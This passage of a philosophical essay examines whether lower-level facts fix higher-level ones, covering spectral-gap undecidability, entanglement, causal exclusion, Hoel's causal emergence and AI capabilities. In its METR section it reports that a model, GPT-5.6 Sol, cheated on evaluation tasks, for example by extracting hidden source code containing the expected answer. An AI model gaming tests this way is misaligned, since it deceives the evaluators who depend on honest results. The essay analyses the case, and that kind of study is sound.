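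4. This system is combined with a gapless one, and a separate state with energy 0 is added. If the computer halts, every other state ends up at least 1 unit above the separate state, which leaves a gap. If it doesn't, the gapless system's continuous range of energies appears at the bottom.

Therefore, no algorithm can decide for every set of interactions whether the system is gapped. As with the magnets, it follows that the standard axioms of mathematics don't settle the question in some cases, although Cubitt and colleagues can't say which ones.

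The reliance on infinity comes from the words "for all sufficiently large L". For any particular L, a computer could in principle calculate the gap to any accuracy. But a lattice may look gapless at every size up to some threshold and then acquire a gap of 1, and no algorithm can calculate the threshold in every case. No method of extrapolating from small lattices to large ones is therefore guaranteed to work every time. The interactions still fix the gap at each size, and the gaps at all sizes fix whether the system is gapped.

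The original models are highly artificial, and Cubitt and colleagues didn't know whether small changes would destroy the effect. Two of them later helped to prove a similar theorem for one-dimensional chains, and a small change does destroy the effect there. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026), in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, explain that the construction divides the chain into segments with a special symbol at each boundary. Each boundary symbol raises the energy, and the segment next to it lowers the energy by very slightly more. The proof depends on this difference, which shrinks extremely fast as the segments get longer. If we raise the energy of each boundary symbol by any fixed amount ε, however small, long segments no longer lower the total energy. A computer can then find out whether the system is gapped by checking chains only up to a certain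 length, which depends on ε but not on the program. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia think no comparably simple change would disrupt the two-dimensional result, but this is unproven.

So an arbitrarily small change in the interactions can make undecidability appear or disappear, but the interactions determine the gap either way. Undecidability is therefore a poor guide to whether determinationism is true.

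### An entangled pair

Quantum mechanics provides a better candidate for a failure to fix. Consider two electrons, and let ↑ and ↓ mean that an electron's spin points up or down along a vertical axis. The pair can be in either of these states, among others:

- **Singlet:** (|↑↓⟩ − |↓↑⟩)/√2
- **Zero-component triplet:** (|↑↓⟩ + |↓↑⟩)/√2

To find the state of the first electron alone, we average over the possibilities for the second. The terms that contain the plus or minus sign connect ↑↓ with ↓↑, and they drop out of the average because the second electron's states ↓ and ↑ are perpendicular. In both cases, this leaves the reduced state ½|↑⟩⟨↑| + ½|↓⟩⟨↓|, and the second electron has the same reduced state. No measurement on one electron alone could distinguish the two states of the pair.

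The pair's total spin nevertheless differs between the triplet and singlet states. In units where Planck's constant divided by 2π is 1, a pair with total spin S has S(S + 1) = 3/2 + 2c, where c is the value of **s**₁·**s**₂, the product of the two spins. This product turns |↑↓⟩ into −¼|↑↓⟩ + ½|↓↑⟩, and |↓↑⟩ into −¼|↓↑⟩ + ½|↑↓⟩. For the triplet state, c is therefore −¼ + ½ = ¼, so S(S + 1) = 2 and S = 1. For the singlet, c is −¼ − ½ = −¾, so S(S + 1) = 0 and S = 0.

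| | Singlet | Zero-component triplet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One electron, measured in any direction | Each result half the time | Each result half the time |
| Both electrons, measured vertically | Always opposite | Always opposite |
| Both electrons, measured in the same horizontal direction | Always opposite | Always the same |
| Total spin | 0 | 1 |

A base consisting of each electron's individual state doesn't fix the total spin, because the total spin differs between the two cases even though the base is the same. A base that includes the pair's joint state does fix it, as we just calculated. Several philosophers have concluded that entangled states are emergent and don't supervene on the parts. Butterfield agrees, given how they formulate supervenience, but he thinks we simply have to decide which theories or properties we are comparing.

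This differs from what Broad had in mind. He thought that the parts and their arrangement, together with a trans-ordinal law, would fix the properties of the whole. No law could determine the total spin from the two single-electron states, since it would have to give both 0 and 1 for the same input. Once we have the joint state, we need no special law, because the rules of quantum mechanics for combining systems are the same for any number of particles.

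A determinationist can therefore accept the example by including joint states in the base. This is reasonable, because joint states belong to fundamental physics, but it means giving up the idea that the lowest-level facts are all facts about single particles. Classical physics made that idea plausible, because there the state of each of two bodies gives the complete state of both. In quantum mechanics, specifying the state of ten two-state particles takes 20 numbers if each particle has a definite state of its own, but 2,046 for an arbitrary joint state.

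### Emergence with reduction

Even a property that follows from the base by a short deduction can be emergent in one sense. In *Less is Different*, Butterfield (2011) takes emergence to be behaviour that is novel and robust compared with some other class of systems, such as the parts or smaller systems of the same kind. Behaviour is robust if it stays the same under different assumptions about the details. Butterfield treats reduction as a kind of deduction, and a valid deduction adds nothing to its premises. He argues that emergence is still compatible with reduction, because what we deduce about the limit of a series of systems can be novel compared with every system in the series.

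One of his examples comes from Henri Poincaré's work on roulette. Suppose a wheel has N red and N black arcs of equal width, which alternate, starting with red. Let the ball's final position run from 0 to 1 around the wheel, and suppose the wheel is biased, so that the probability of a position between a and b is b² − a². Adding this up over the black arcs gives:

P(black) = ½ + 1/(4N)

With one arc of each colour, black comes up 75% of the time. With 18 of each, it comes up about 51.4% of the time, and as the number of arcs increases without limit, the probability approaches ½. A different bias would change the figures for any finite number of arcs, but the limit is still ½ as long as the probability is spread smoothly around the wheel. These equal chances are robust because they hold whatever the smooth bias, and novel because no wheel with finitely many arcs gives equal chances for every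 such bias. Yet we have deduced them from facts about the arcs and the ball.

No real wheel has infinitely many arcs, since they would have to be narrower than atoms. Butterfield therefore adds that a weaker form of the novel behaviour already appears in finite systems, and that only this weaker form is physically real. On an ordinary wheel, the chances are nearly equal for any moderate bias. Similarly, in the standard theory, only an infinite amount of water has a perfectly sharp boiling point, but the change in a real kettle is sharp enough for practical purposes. Physicists can therefore need infinite systems in their theories, as Gu and colleagues say, even though no real system has the peculiar properties of an infinite one.

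All four of Butterfield's main examples involve limits, so a critic could say that emergence is compatible with reduction only in such cases. *Appearing Out of Nowhere* (2014) replies that, even if this is right, the two are still sometimes compatible. Butterfield doubts that emergence always involves a limit.

Some philosophers think a reduction must leave nothing novel at the higher level, so they will say the equal chances haven't been reduced. Butterfield regards this as partly a dispute about the word "reduction". But it doesn't follow that the arcs and the bias don't determine the chances, because the formula gives the chance of black for every N.

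## Whether higher-level facts have effects of their own

Ann burns her hand and drops the pan she is holding. We would normally say the pain made her drop it. If her pain is brain state N, this is an ordinary case of one physical event causing another. But if her pain is distinct from N, it isn't clear what the pain contributes, because N seems sufficient to make her fingers open. Jaegwon Kim developed this worry into the exclusion argument against nonreductive physicalism.

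### The exclusion argument

1. Mental properties and their instances are distinct from physical ones.
2. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause.
3. Effects aren't systematically overdetermined. Two assassins might happen to fire fatal shots at the same moment, so that one death has two sufficient causes, but this isn't what happens every time someone drops a pan.
4. Therefore, mental properties and their instances have no physical effects.

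The same reasoning applies to metabolism and gliders if they are distinct from everything at the lower level.

Ann's pain might still have mental effects, such as making her sad. Thomasson (1998), in *A Nonreductivist Solution to Mental Causation*, explains why Kim thinks this doesn't help. Suppose that brain state N* fixes Ann's sadness. Then her pain and N* both seem to explain why she is sad, since her pain caused the sadness and N* is enough for it. Kim thinks these explanations compete unless the pain causes the sadness by causing N*. But N already causes N*, so the pain is redundant again.

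A reductionist avoids the conclusion by denying the first premise. If the pain is N, Ann's fingers opened because of one cause with two names. Identifying only this instance of pain with this instance of N also helps, as Kim allows, because the pain then has all the effects of that instance of N. But we can still ask whether it opened her fingers because it was a pain. In Fred Dretske's example, a soprano's singing shatters a glass because of its pitch, and the meaning of the words makes no difference.

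Strong emergentists can deny the second premise, since Broad's extra laws might make particles move in ways that physical causes alone can't explain. Nonreductive determinationists usually accept the second premise and question the third. Either assassin could have missed, but N can't occur without the pain if N fixes it, so it is no coincidence that both causes are present. This makes overdetermination less objectionable, but it leaves open what the pain contributes.

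### The pigeon and the scarlet card

Stephen Yablo answers that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning that it should include just enough detail to bring about the effect. Suppose a pigeon trained to peck only at red things pecks at a scarlet card. The card's being scarlet was enough for the pecking but wasn't required, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson card. The card's being red was both enough and required. Yablo concludes that redness is the better candidate for the cause, and that pain can similarly be a better candidate than N if Ann would have dropped the pan in any brain state that hurt as much.

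Yablo's answer relies on pain being related to N as red is to scarlet. This is doubtful, because shades of red differ in hue and brightness, the same features that make them red, whereas the neurons of humans and octopuses may differ in ways that have nothing to do with how much something hurts. Proportionality can also favour odd causes. If the pigeon also pecks whenever someone tickles it, then even when nobody has tickled it, "the card was red or someone tickled the pigeon" is more proportional to the pecking than "the card was red".

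Even if Yablo is right about the pigeon, redness may be a physical property, such as reflecting mostly long-wavelength light. Proportionality would then favour a less specific physical property over a more specific one. Proportionality supports nonreductionism only if we already have reason to think that the less specific property isn't physical.

### Making a difference

Christian List and Peter Menzies reached a similar conclusion in 2009 by treating causes as difference-makers. On their account, C makes a difference to E if and only if both of these are true:

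- If C obtained, E would obtain.
- If C didn't obtain, E wouldn't obtain.

The card's being scarlet passes the first test, but whether it passes the second depends on which card the trainer would have used otherwise. If the trainer would have picked a crimson card, the pigeon would still have pecked, so the card's being red made a difference but its being scarlet didn't. If the only other card was green, both made a difference. List and Menzies therefore think that whether a cause at one level excludes a cause at another depends on the facts of the case, and that a higher-level cause sometimes excludes its own base.

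If they are right, the exclusion argument uses "cause" in two senses. Its second premise is that the effect has a *sufficient* physical cause, and a cause need only pass the first test to be sufficient. N may be sufficient for Ann's dropping the pan even though the pain, rather than N, makes the difference.

Determination helps the pain pass the second test. If N determines the pain, Ann could have lacked the pain only by being in a different physical state, and then she would probably have held on to the pan. A dualist who thinks the linking laws could have failed must also consider a situation in which Ann is in N without pain. She would still drop the pan, so on this view it is much less clear that the pain makes a difference.

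Kim could object that a cause must produce its effect, for example by transferring energy to it, and that making a difference isn't enough. This is somewhat plausible for colliding billiard balls. But a gardener who forgets to water his plants transfers nothing to them, and we still say he caused them to die.

### Separating causes from bases

Thomasson avoids the competition in another way, by distinguishing causation from determination. A sock comes out of the dryer pink, and its owner asks why. His roommate could say that the owner washed it with a new red sweatshirt, or that its microstructure reflects the wavelengths that make up pink. Both answers can be true. The first gives the cause, an earlier event that turned the sock pink. The second gives what determines the colour, the microstructure that makes the sock pink now.

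In Ann's case, Thomasson would say that the pain causes the sadness, N causes N*, and N* determines the sadness. On this view, neither the sadness nor N* has two causes. N doesn't cause the sadness by way of N*, because N* determines the sadness rather than causing it. Thomasson adds that causal relations at the higher level depend on those at the lower level. For example, speculation can cause a stock-market crash only if phone calls or other physical interactions connect the speculators with the traders.

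The drawback is that causation never crosses levels. Thomasson admits that, strictly speaking, a drug can't cause a headache to stop. The drug changes the blood flow in the brain, and the new blood flow determines that the headache is over. Thomasson also admits that Julie's decision to swing a bat can't, strictly speaking, cause the ball to break a window or the glass to move, though it can cause an act of vandalism.

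This concedes the conclusion of the exclusion argument as stated above, since pains and decisions still have no physical effects. Thomasson thinks the alternatives are worse for someone who refuses to identify even particular pains with physical events. Her view is a good reply to Kim's claim that the two explanations of the sadness compete, but it doesn't show that the pain adds anything to N and N*, which together are already enough for the sadness. A reductionist can also say that the sock's colour simply is its microstructure. Thomasson makes a similar concession about hard cookies and strong molecular bonds, and says the case for nonreductionism about minds has to come from elsewhere.

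### Measuring causation in bits

Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013), in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, tried to settle the matter by calculation. They use a measure called effective information. We put a system into each of its possible states equally often and record what state it is in at the next tick. Effective information is how much the first state tells us, on average, about the second:

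EI = H(next state) − average H(next state, given the present one)

H measures uncertainty in bits, so a choice among eight equally likely states has an H of 3 bits. If grouping states together raises the score, Hoel and colleagues call this causal emergence.

*When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) gives the clearest example, a system with eight states. From any of states 1 to 7, the system moves to one of those seven states, each with probability 1/7. From state 8, it always stays where it is.

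1. If we start in each state equally often, each of the eight states is also equally likely at the next tick. For example, the probability of state 1 is 7/8 × 1/7 = 1/8. So H(next state) is 3 bits.
2. Starting in any of the first seven states leaves log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits of uncertainty, and starting in state 8 leaves none. The average is 7/8 × 2.81 ≈ 2.46 bits.
3. The effective information is therefore about 3 − 2.46 = 0.54 bits. (Hoel gives 0.55.)
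4. Now group states 1 to 7 together as A, and call state 8 B. A always leads to A, and B always leads to B.
5. If we start in A and B equally often, H(next state) is 1 bit, and no uncertainty remains once we know the starting group. The effective information is 1 bit.

The gain doesn't require chance. Hoel also describes six logic gates, each of which is on if and only if both its inputs were on at the previous tick, and grouping raises their score from 2.43 bits to 3. We can reproduce these figures with three pairs of gates in which each pair takes its inputs from another pair. If all states are equally likely, both gates in a pair are on a quarter of the time, which gives 0.81 bits per pair. If we instead group each pair's states into "both on" and "not both on" and try these equally often, we get 1 bit per pair.

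### Where the extra information comes from

In steps 1 to 3, we started in state 8 an eighth of the time, but in step 5 we started there half of the time. Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, acknowledges that critics, among them Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee, have objected to the uniform distribution. The eight-state system shows how much depends on it:

| How often we start in state 8 | Eight separate states | Groups A and B |
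| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/8 of the time | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits |
| 1/2 of the time | 1 bit | 1 bit |

(In each row, we divide the remaining starts equally among states 1 to 7.) If we use the same weights at both levels, the advantage disappears. This is true in general, because grouping only discards distinctions. With matching weights, it can never increase the information one state carries about the next.

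The lower-level score also depends on how many states we divide A into, even though this doesn't change how A and B behave. With 1,000 states, 999 of them in A and moving at random among themselves, the lower-level score falls to about 0.011 bits, while the score for the two groups is still 1 bit.

Hoel has a reasonable defence of using different weights. To test whether a light switch controls a bulb, we put the switch in the on and off positions equally often. We don't weight each position by how many arrangements of the switch's atoms correspond to it. This shows that equal weights on higher-level states suit certain experiments, but it doesn't show that the switch has causal powers that its atoms lack.

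The score also depends on how the states are grouped. If we group states 1 to 6 together and put state 7 with state 8, it is only about 0.15 bits. Hoel and colleagues avoid an arbitrary choice by searching for the grouping with the highest score, but that grouping can combine states with different effects. In another of Hoel's eight-state systems, the best grouping again combines the first seven states, although state 1 never leads to state 6 or 7 and state 4 leads to one of them with probability 3/7.

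This is harmless if we care only about whether the system stays in the group, but in other cases the differences between states matter. Total cholesterol, for example, includes LDL and HDL, which have different associations with heart disease, so we can't say what raising it would do until we know which kind we are raising. Effective information gives a definite answer by averaging equally over the states in a group, but real interventions needn't produce that equal mixture.

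### Hoel's revised theory

Hoel revised the theory in 2025 and published the revised version in *Quantifying emergent complexity* (Hoel 2026). The new measure combines determinism (how reliably a state leads to a particular next state) with specificity (how little the effects of different states overlap). It equals effective information divided by log₂ n, where n is the number of states, so it lies between 0 and 1. For the system with seven random states, it rises from about 0.18 to 1 after grouping.

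Hoel still recommends uniform weights but no longer requires them. To see why, suppose that eight states form two blocks of four, and that the system moves at random within whichever block it starts in. In the long run, it can spend an eighth of its time in each state and half of its time in each block, so the weights match at the two levels. The effective information is 1 bit both before and after grouping, so the old theory finds no causal emergence, but the new score rises from 1/3 to 1.

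This answers the objection about weights, but the blocks don't carry any more information than the separate states. The score rises because we divide 1 bit by 3 for the eight states and by 1 for the two blocks. Only a third of what the eight-state description records about the present helps to predict the next state, whereas everything in the two-block description does.

The revised theory also credits more than one level. Hoel starts with the separate states, merges them into larger and larger groups, and credits each step with any increase in the score. He discards groupings that misdescribe how the system develops. Suppose state 1 always leads to state 2, and states 2 and 3 always lead to state 3. If we group states 1 and 2, the group-level description implies a 1/4 chance that the system is still in the group after two ticks, when in fact it will certainly have left.

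Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, extend the method from a single path to every possible grouping, of which there are 4,140 for eight states. They credit a grouping with a contribution only if it scores higher than every finer grouping that can be merged into it. In one five-state system, only five of the 52 groupings contribute anything. The largest contribution comes from the grouping one would naturally choose, which separates the starting state, the two states that form a cycle, and the two states where the system ends up.

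*Consilience in Causation* reports causal emergence on more than a dozen other measures of causation, so the phenomenon is unlikely to depend on one formula, but this doesn't establish whether it exists in fundamental physics. If every state leads to just one next state, and no two states lead to the same one, the score is already 1 and grouping states can't improve it. Walker (2016), in *More is Not Just Different, its Causal*, asks how causal emergence could fit with physical laws that are reversible in this way. Hoel replies that a model with a perfect score would have to cover the whole universe, which would leave nobody outside it to intervene. That may be right, but it makes causal emergence a feature of models of parts of the world, and not obviously of the world as a whole.

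### Better explanations from the same base

These measures can help us choose an explanation. If someone asks why the system isn't in state 8, "It was in A" is a better answer than "It was in state 3", because any other state in A would also have kept the system out of state 8. Hoel makes the same point about a thermostat that reads 20°C. The temperature of the room explains the reading better than the exact positions and motions of the particles, since many other arrangements would have produced the same reading.

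Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, takes Hoel to be making the stronger claim that large systems can contain causal information that is relevant to predicting their behavior but doesn't reduce to causal information about their building blocks. The eight-state system doesn't support that claim. We calculated how A and B behave from the probabilities for the eight states, and anyone who knows those probabilities and the present state can predict the next group perfectly.

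For the same reason, no score of this kind could show that the base fails to fix the higher-level facts. Two systems with the same lower-level probabilities always get the same scores if we group their states and choose the weights in the same way. Hoel and colleagues accept that the higher level supervenes on the lower one even when the higher level has the higher score.

The scores don't refute the exclusion argument either. State 3 is sufficient for the system to be in A at the next tick, so the effect has a sufficient lower-level cause. State 3 isn't necessary, because any of six other states would have had the same effect, and this is why A is more proportional to the effect. But as with the panel of switches, a reductionist can identify being in A with the less specific lower-level fact of being in one of states 1 to 7, and agree that this fact has effects.

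## Whether parameters fix an AI system's capabilities

Given any text, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. It calculates these probabilities using its parameters (or weights), which are numbers set during training. A large model has many billions of parameters.

1. The code divides the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers.
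2. It combines these numbers with the parameters, mostly by multiplying and adding, until it has a score for every token that could come next.
3. It converts the scores into probabilities. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is e^(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of e^(zⱼ/T) over all tokens j. T is a setting called the temperature.
4. It picks a token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again with the longer text.

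Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1. Their probabilities are about 73% and 27% at a temperature of 1, and about 88% and 12% at a temperature of 0.5. At a temperature of 0, the code always picks the token with the highest score.

The parameters alone don't even fix the scores, because the scores also depend on the program that uses the parameters. If the parameters are 2 and 3, a program that computes 2x + 3 turns 5 into 13, and one that computes 3x + 2 turns 5 into 17. So the base has to include the model's code, just as the base for the Game of Life has to include the game's rule.

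### What a capability is

According to *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), researchers often credit a model with a capability because it does well on tasks that supposedly require it, but they have no rigorous account of what a capability is. One definition it suggests is:

f|_A ≈ g

Model f has capability g over domain A if its outputs approximately match those of g for inputs in A. For example, g could be addition and A could be all pairs of three-digit numbers. If two models give the same outputs for every input, either both have this capability or neither does. So if the parameters and code fix the outputs, or at least their probabilities, they also fix the capability. And because the parameters are finitely many numbers of limited precision, we could in principle define the capability by listing every parameter setting that produces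 it, as with the panel of switches.

It is less clear how to apply this definition to a task that takes hundreds of steps. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports Harding and Sharadin's account, on which a system can do X exactly when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". It also distinguishes competence (having a capability) from performance (displaying it successfully). But whether a system would succeed if it tried may depend on the circumstances. Many people can multiply two four-digit numbers on paper but not in their heads, so whether they can do it depends on whether they may use paper.

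### One model with two harnesses

For a language model, much of this depends on the harness, the software that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and stopping rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses for the same model, which OpenAI released in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes for later use. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning across requests and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off.

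Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. These two scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts, but the difference is large at every setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
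| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why the harness mattered so much for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models are more capable than their scores suggest, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the same conclusion.

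So the parameters and the model's code don't fix the score on ARC-AGI-3. A determinationist can respond by adding the harness to the base, or she can keep the smaller base and include the harness in the description of the capability. Astra scores 99.9% with one harness at high effort and 54.8% with the other, and both scores are facts about the same parameters. A table could list every possible harness with the model's expected score for each. If the rest of the test stays the same, the parameters and code fix the whole table, and the choice of harness only determines which row applies.

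Which row gives Astra's real capability depends on how much help a model can receive while the capability still counts as its own. The parameters don't determine this, so we have to decide it. When the worse harness keeps deleting the model's reasoning, it is fairly plausible that the better harness reveals a competence the worse one hides. But if we credit a model with whatever it could do in some harness or other, we will credit it with far too much, since a harness could contain the solutions. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, where it could write and run its own programs, and attributes those results to the model and its tools together.

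Butterfield objects that one can make determination trivial by adding to the base, so a determinationist should say in advance what the base contains. For an AI system, it should contain the parameters, the code, the harness and the rule for picking tokens, as well as the contents of the web if the system can search it. The next example suggests that even this isn't enough.

### Different answers at temperature zero

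A model that picks tokens at random will sometimes succeed at a task and sometimes fail. This is compatible with determination if a capability is defined by how often the model succeeds, because the base can fix the probability of success without fixing the result of each attempt. At temperature zero, however, the model makes no random choices, so we would expect the same prompt always to produce the same answer.

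Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a test of this. The researchers gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City".

The cause was rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose that a computer keeps only three significant digits. Then:

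- (1000 + 4) + 4 = 1000, because 1004 rounds to 1000 each time.
- 1000 + (4 + 4) = 1010, because 1008 rounds to 1010.

A server usually processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers, and therefore how the sums are rounded. If two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny difference in rounding can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

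Researchers at Thinking Machines point out that multiplying the same two matrices repeatedly on a graphics processor gives results identical down to the last bit. They therefore reject the common explanation that answers vary because the processor does many calculations at once, which may finish in a different order each time. When they rewrote the code to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a speed test with a smaller model, this change increased the server's time from 26 seconds to 42.

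On an ordinary server, the parameters, code and prompt don't fix the answer by themselves, but they do together with all the other requests the server is processing. Similarly, whether a glider is the easternmost one on the grid depends on more than the glider's own cells. What Thinking Machines calls "nondeterminism" is therefore not evidence of a gap between the levels, since it disappears when the base includes the batch size.

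These differences don't always affect whether the model answers correctly. Both answers about Feynman's birthplace are right, because Queens is in New York City. But *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the batch size and the number and version of the processors can affect accuracy. This is a particular problem for models that reason at length before answering, because a small rounding difference early on can lead to a different chain of reasoning. The exact percentage of questions a model gets right may therefore depend on the hardware, even if the vaguer fact that it can usually answer them doesn't.

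### Three time horizons from the same runs

Sometimes a capability seems to vary even though nothing in the base does. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same type of harness. On one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

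| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

For example, suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length. It solves four honestly, passes three by cheating and fails the other three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% (four out of seven) if the cheating runs are excluded. The model therefore succeeds on tasks of this length less than half the time under METR's usual method, which counts cheating as failure, but more than half the time under the other two.

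The parameters, the harness and even the runs are the same in every row of METR's table, and only the definition of success changes. The number depends on what we are counting, just as Frege's soldiers are 1 army but 5 divisions. The base can fix both how long a task Sol can complete within the rules and how long a task it can pass by any means.

A run in which Sol extracts the answer doesn't show whether it would have succeeded by honest means, which is a reason to leave out the runs with cheating when measuring competence. But leaving them out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is one reason the interval in that row is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. This limits what METR could learn from its tests, but it doesn't imply that there is nothing to learn. METR also thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks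 can affect how often a model cheats, so the prompts and wording belong in the base as well.

### "Emergent abilities"

The most popular argument that AI capabilities are emergent is based on model size. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They infer that such an ability can't be predicted just by extrapolating from smaller models. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, give the example of a three-digit addition test. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% right and one with 13 billion got 8%, but one with 175 billion got 80%.

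Such jumps surprised people. Wei and colleagues describe a test of whether models understand a word in context. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on one version of the test, and GPT-3's developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the reason. But Google's PaLM, which had a broadly similar design and 540 billion parameters, later did better than chance.

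Emergence in this sense is a relation between a large model and smaller models, rather than between a whole and its own parts, as in Broad's sense. An ability could be emergent in the first sense even if each model's parameters fixed everything the model could do.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps resulted from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and gets a point only if all ten are right. If a model has the same chance p of getting each token right, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting the point is p¹⁰.

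| Chance of getting each token right | Average number right out of ten | Chance of getting all ten right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

The improvement from 0.5 to 0.8 is larger than the one from 0.8 to 0.99, but it hardly shows in the last column. On a test of 100 questions, a model that gets each token right half the time would usually score zero, and someone who saw only this score might conclude that it couldn't do the task at all. The effect depends on the errors being at least roughly independent. If every answer were either completely right or completely wrong, a model that got 80% of tokens right would also get 80% of answers right.

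Multiple-choice tests can produce jumps in another way, because a model gets the point if and only if it assigns the right option the highest probability. With two options per question, if the probability of the right one rises from 0.49 to 0.51 on every question, the score rises from 0% to 100%.

Wei and colleagues had already considered part of this explanation. They found that on six tasks, as small models increased in size, they assigned higher probabilities to the right answers even while their scores stayed close to chance. But they thought all-or-nothing scoring of long answers was at best an incomplete explanation, because scores also jumped on classification tasks.

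Later work suggests that not every jump comes from the scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured the probability that models assigned to the right answers on two multiple-choice tests. That probability began to rise only once the models were good enough at predicting text in general. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports sudden changes in several continuous measures at once, including word length, and takes this as evidence that the models really reorganise. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

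Determinationism doesn't depend on who is right. The same models' answers can produce a smooth curve or one with a jump, depending on the measure. Even if some jumps remain on every reasonable measure, they show only that models with different parameters can differ greatly in capability when one is slightly larger than the other.

### Same size, different abilities

Research on random seeds gives a stronger reason to doubt that a model's size fixes its abilities. A seed is a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the parameters' starting values and the order of the data. Most studies of scale train only one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models at each size, using the same data and settings but different seeds.

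In one experiment, models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, some models did well and others did badly, with few in between. In such experiments, scores rose smoothly with size for some random seeds and jumped for others.

As models get larger, their average score can rise gradually while their most common score jumps. Suppose, as a simplified case, that every model scores either 0 or 1, and the proportion scoring 1 rises from 40% at one size to 60% at the next. The average score rises only from 0.4 to 0.6, but the most common score jumps from 0 to 1. A researcher who trains one model of each size may see a jump at either of these sizes, at another size or not at all.

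The two groups also appeared when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, based on the token that each model found hardest to predict, so they aren't just the result of all-or-nothing scoring. The researchers found something similar in a model with half a billion parameters. They reset its last layers at random in 80 ways and trained each version further on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the 80 models scored close to zero because they hadn't learned to answer in the right format. At 10%, some had learned the format and others hadn't. Above 20%, all 80 scored about as well as guessing or better.

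In a third experiment, models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two different rules. Roughly, the first rule is to move the main auxiliary verb to the front, and the second is to move whichever auxiliary comes first. For "The dog that can swim does bark", the first rule gives "Does the dog that can swim bark?" and the second gives "Can the dog that swim does bark?" Most of the larger models applied the first rule, which is correct, every time, but some applied the second every time.

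These are small models, and in the multiple-choice experiment only the last layers started afresh, so we can't be sure how much seeds matter for the largest models. But the experiments show that size, data and training settings together can fail to fix an ability. The trained parameters may still fix it, since models with different seeds start and end with different parameters.

### A stricter test for emergence

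Krakauer and colleagues think something is emergent only if a simpler description of the system, using fewer variables, can predict its behaviour without the microscopic details. For example, engineers can predict how water will flow through a pipe from properties like its pressure, without keeping track of its molecules. Emergence in this sense doesn't require a sudden change, and a sudden or surprising improvement isn't enough for it. A program may do nothing useful until someone writes its last line, but Krakauer and colleagues deny that this sudden improvement makes its new ability emergent.

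Krakauer and colleagues also doubt that the jumps in test scores are much like water freezing. Temperature is a single quantity, whereas the "scale" of a language model covers a huge number of parameters, a huge body of text, or both. Unlike a model in training, freezing water also doesn't absorb detailed information from its environment. If training in effect programs a model to do something, they would hardly call the result emergent.

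To show that a language model's ability is emergent, researchers would therefore have to find variables inside the model that explain the ability better than a list of its weights and activations (the numbers it computes while running) does. Krakauer and colleagues discuss several promising cases, including a network trained on moves in the board game Othello that seems to have formed an internal representation of the board. But other researchers have argued that this representation is a large collection of rules of thumb, and the evidence that the network uses it to predict legal moves is weak. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that the evidence for emergence in language models is provocative but incomplete.

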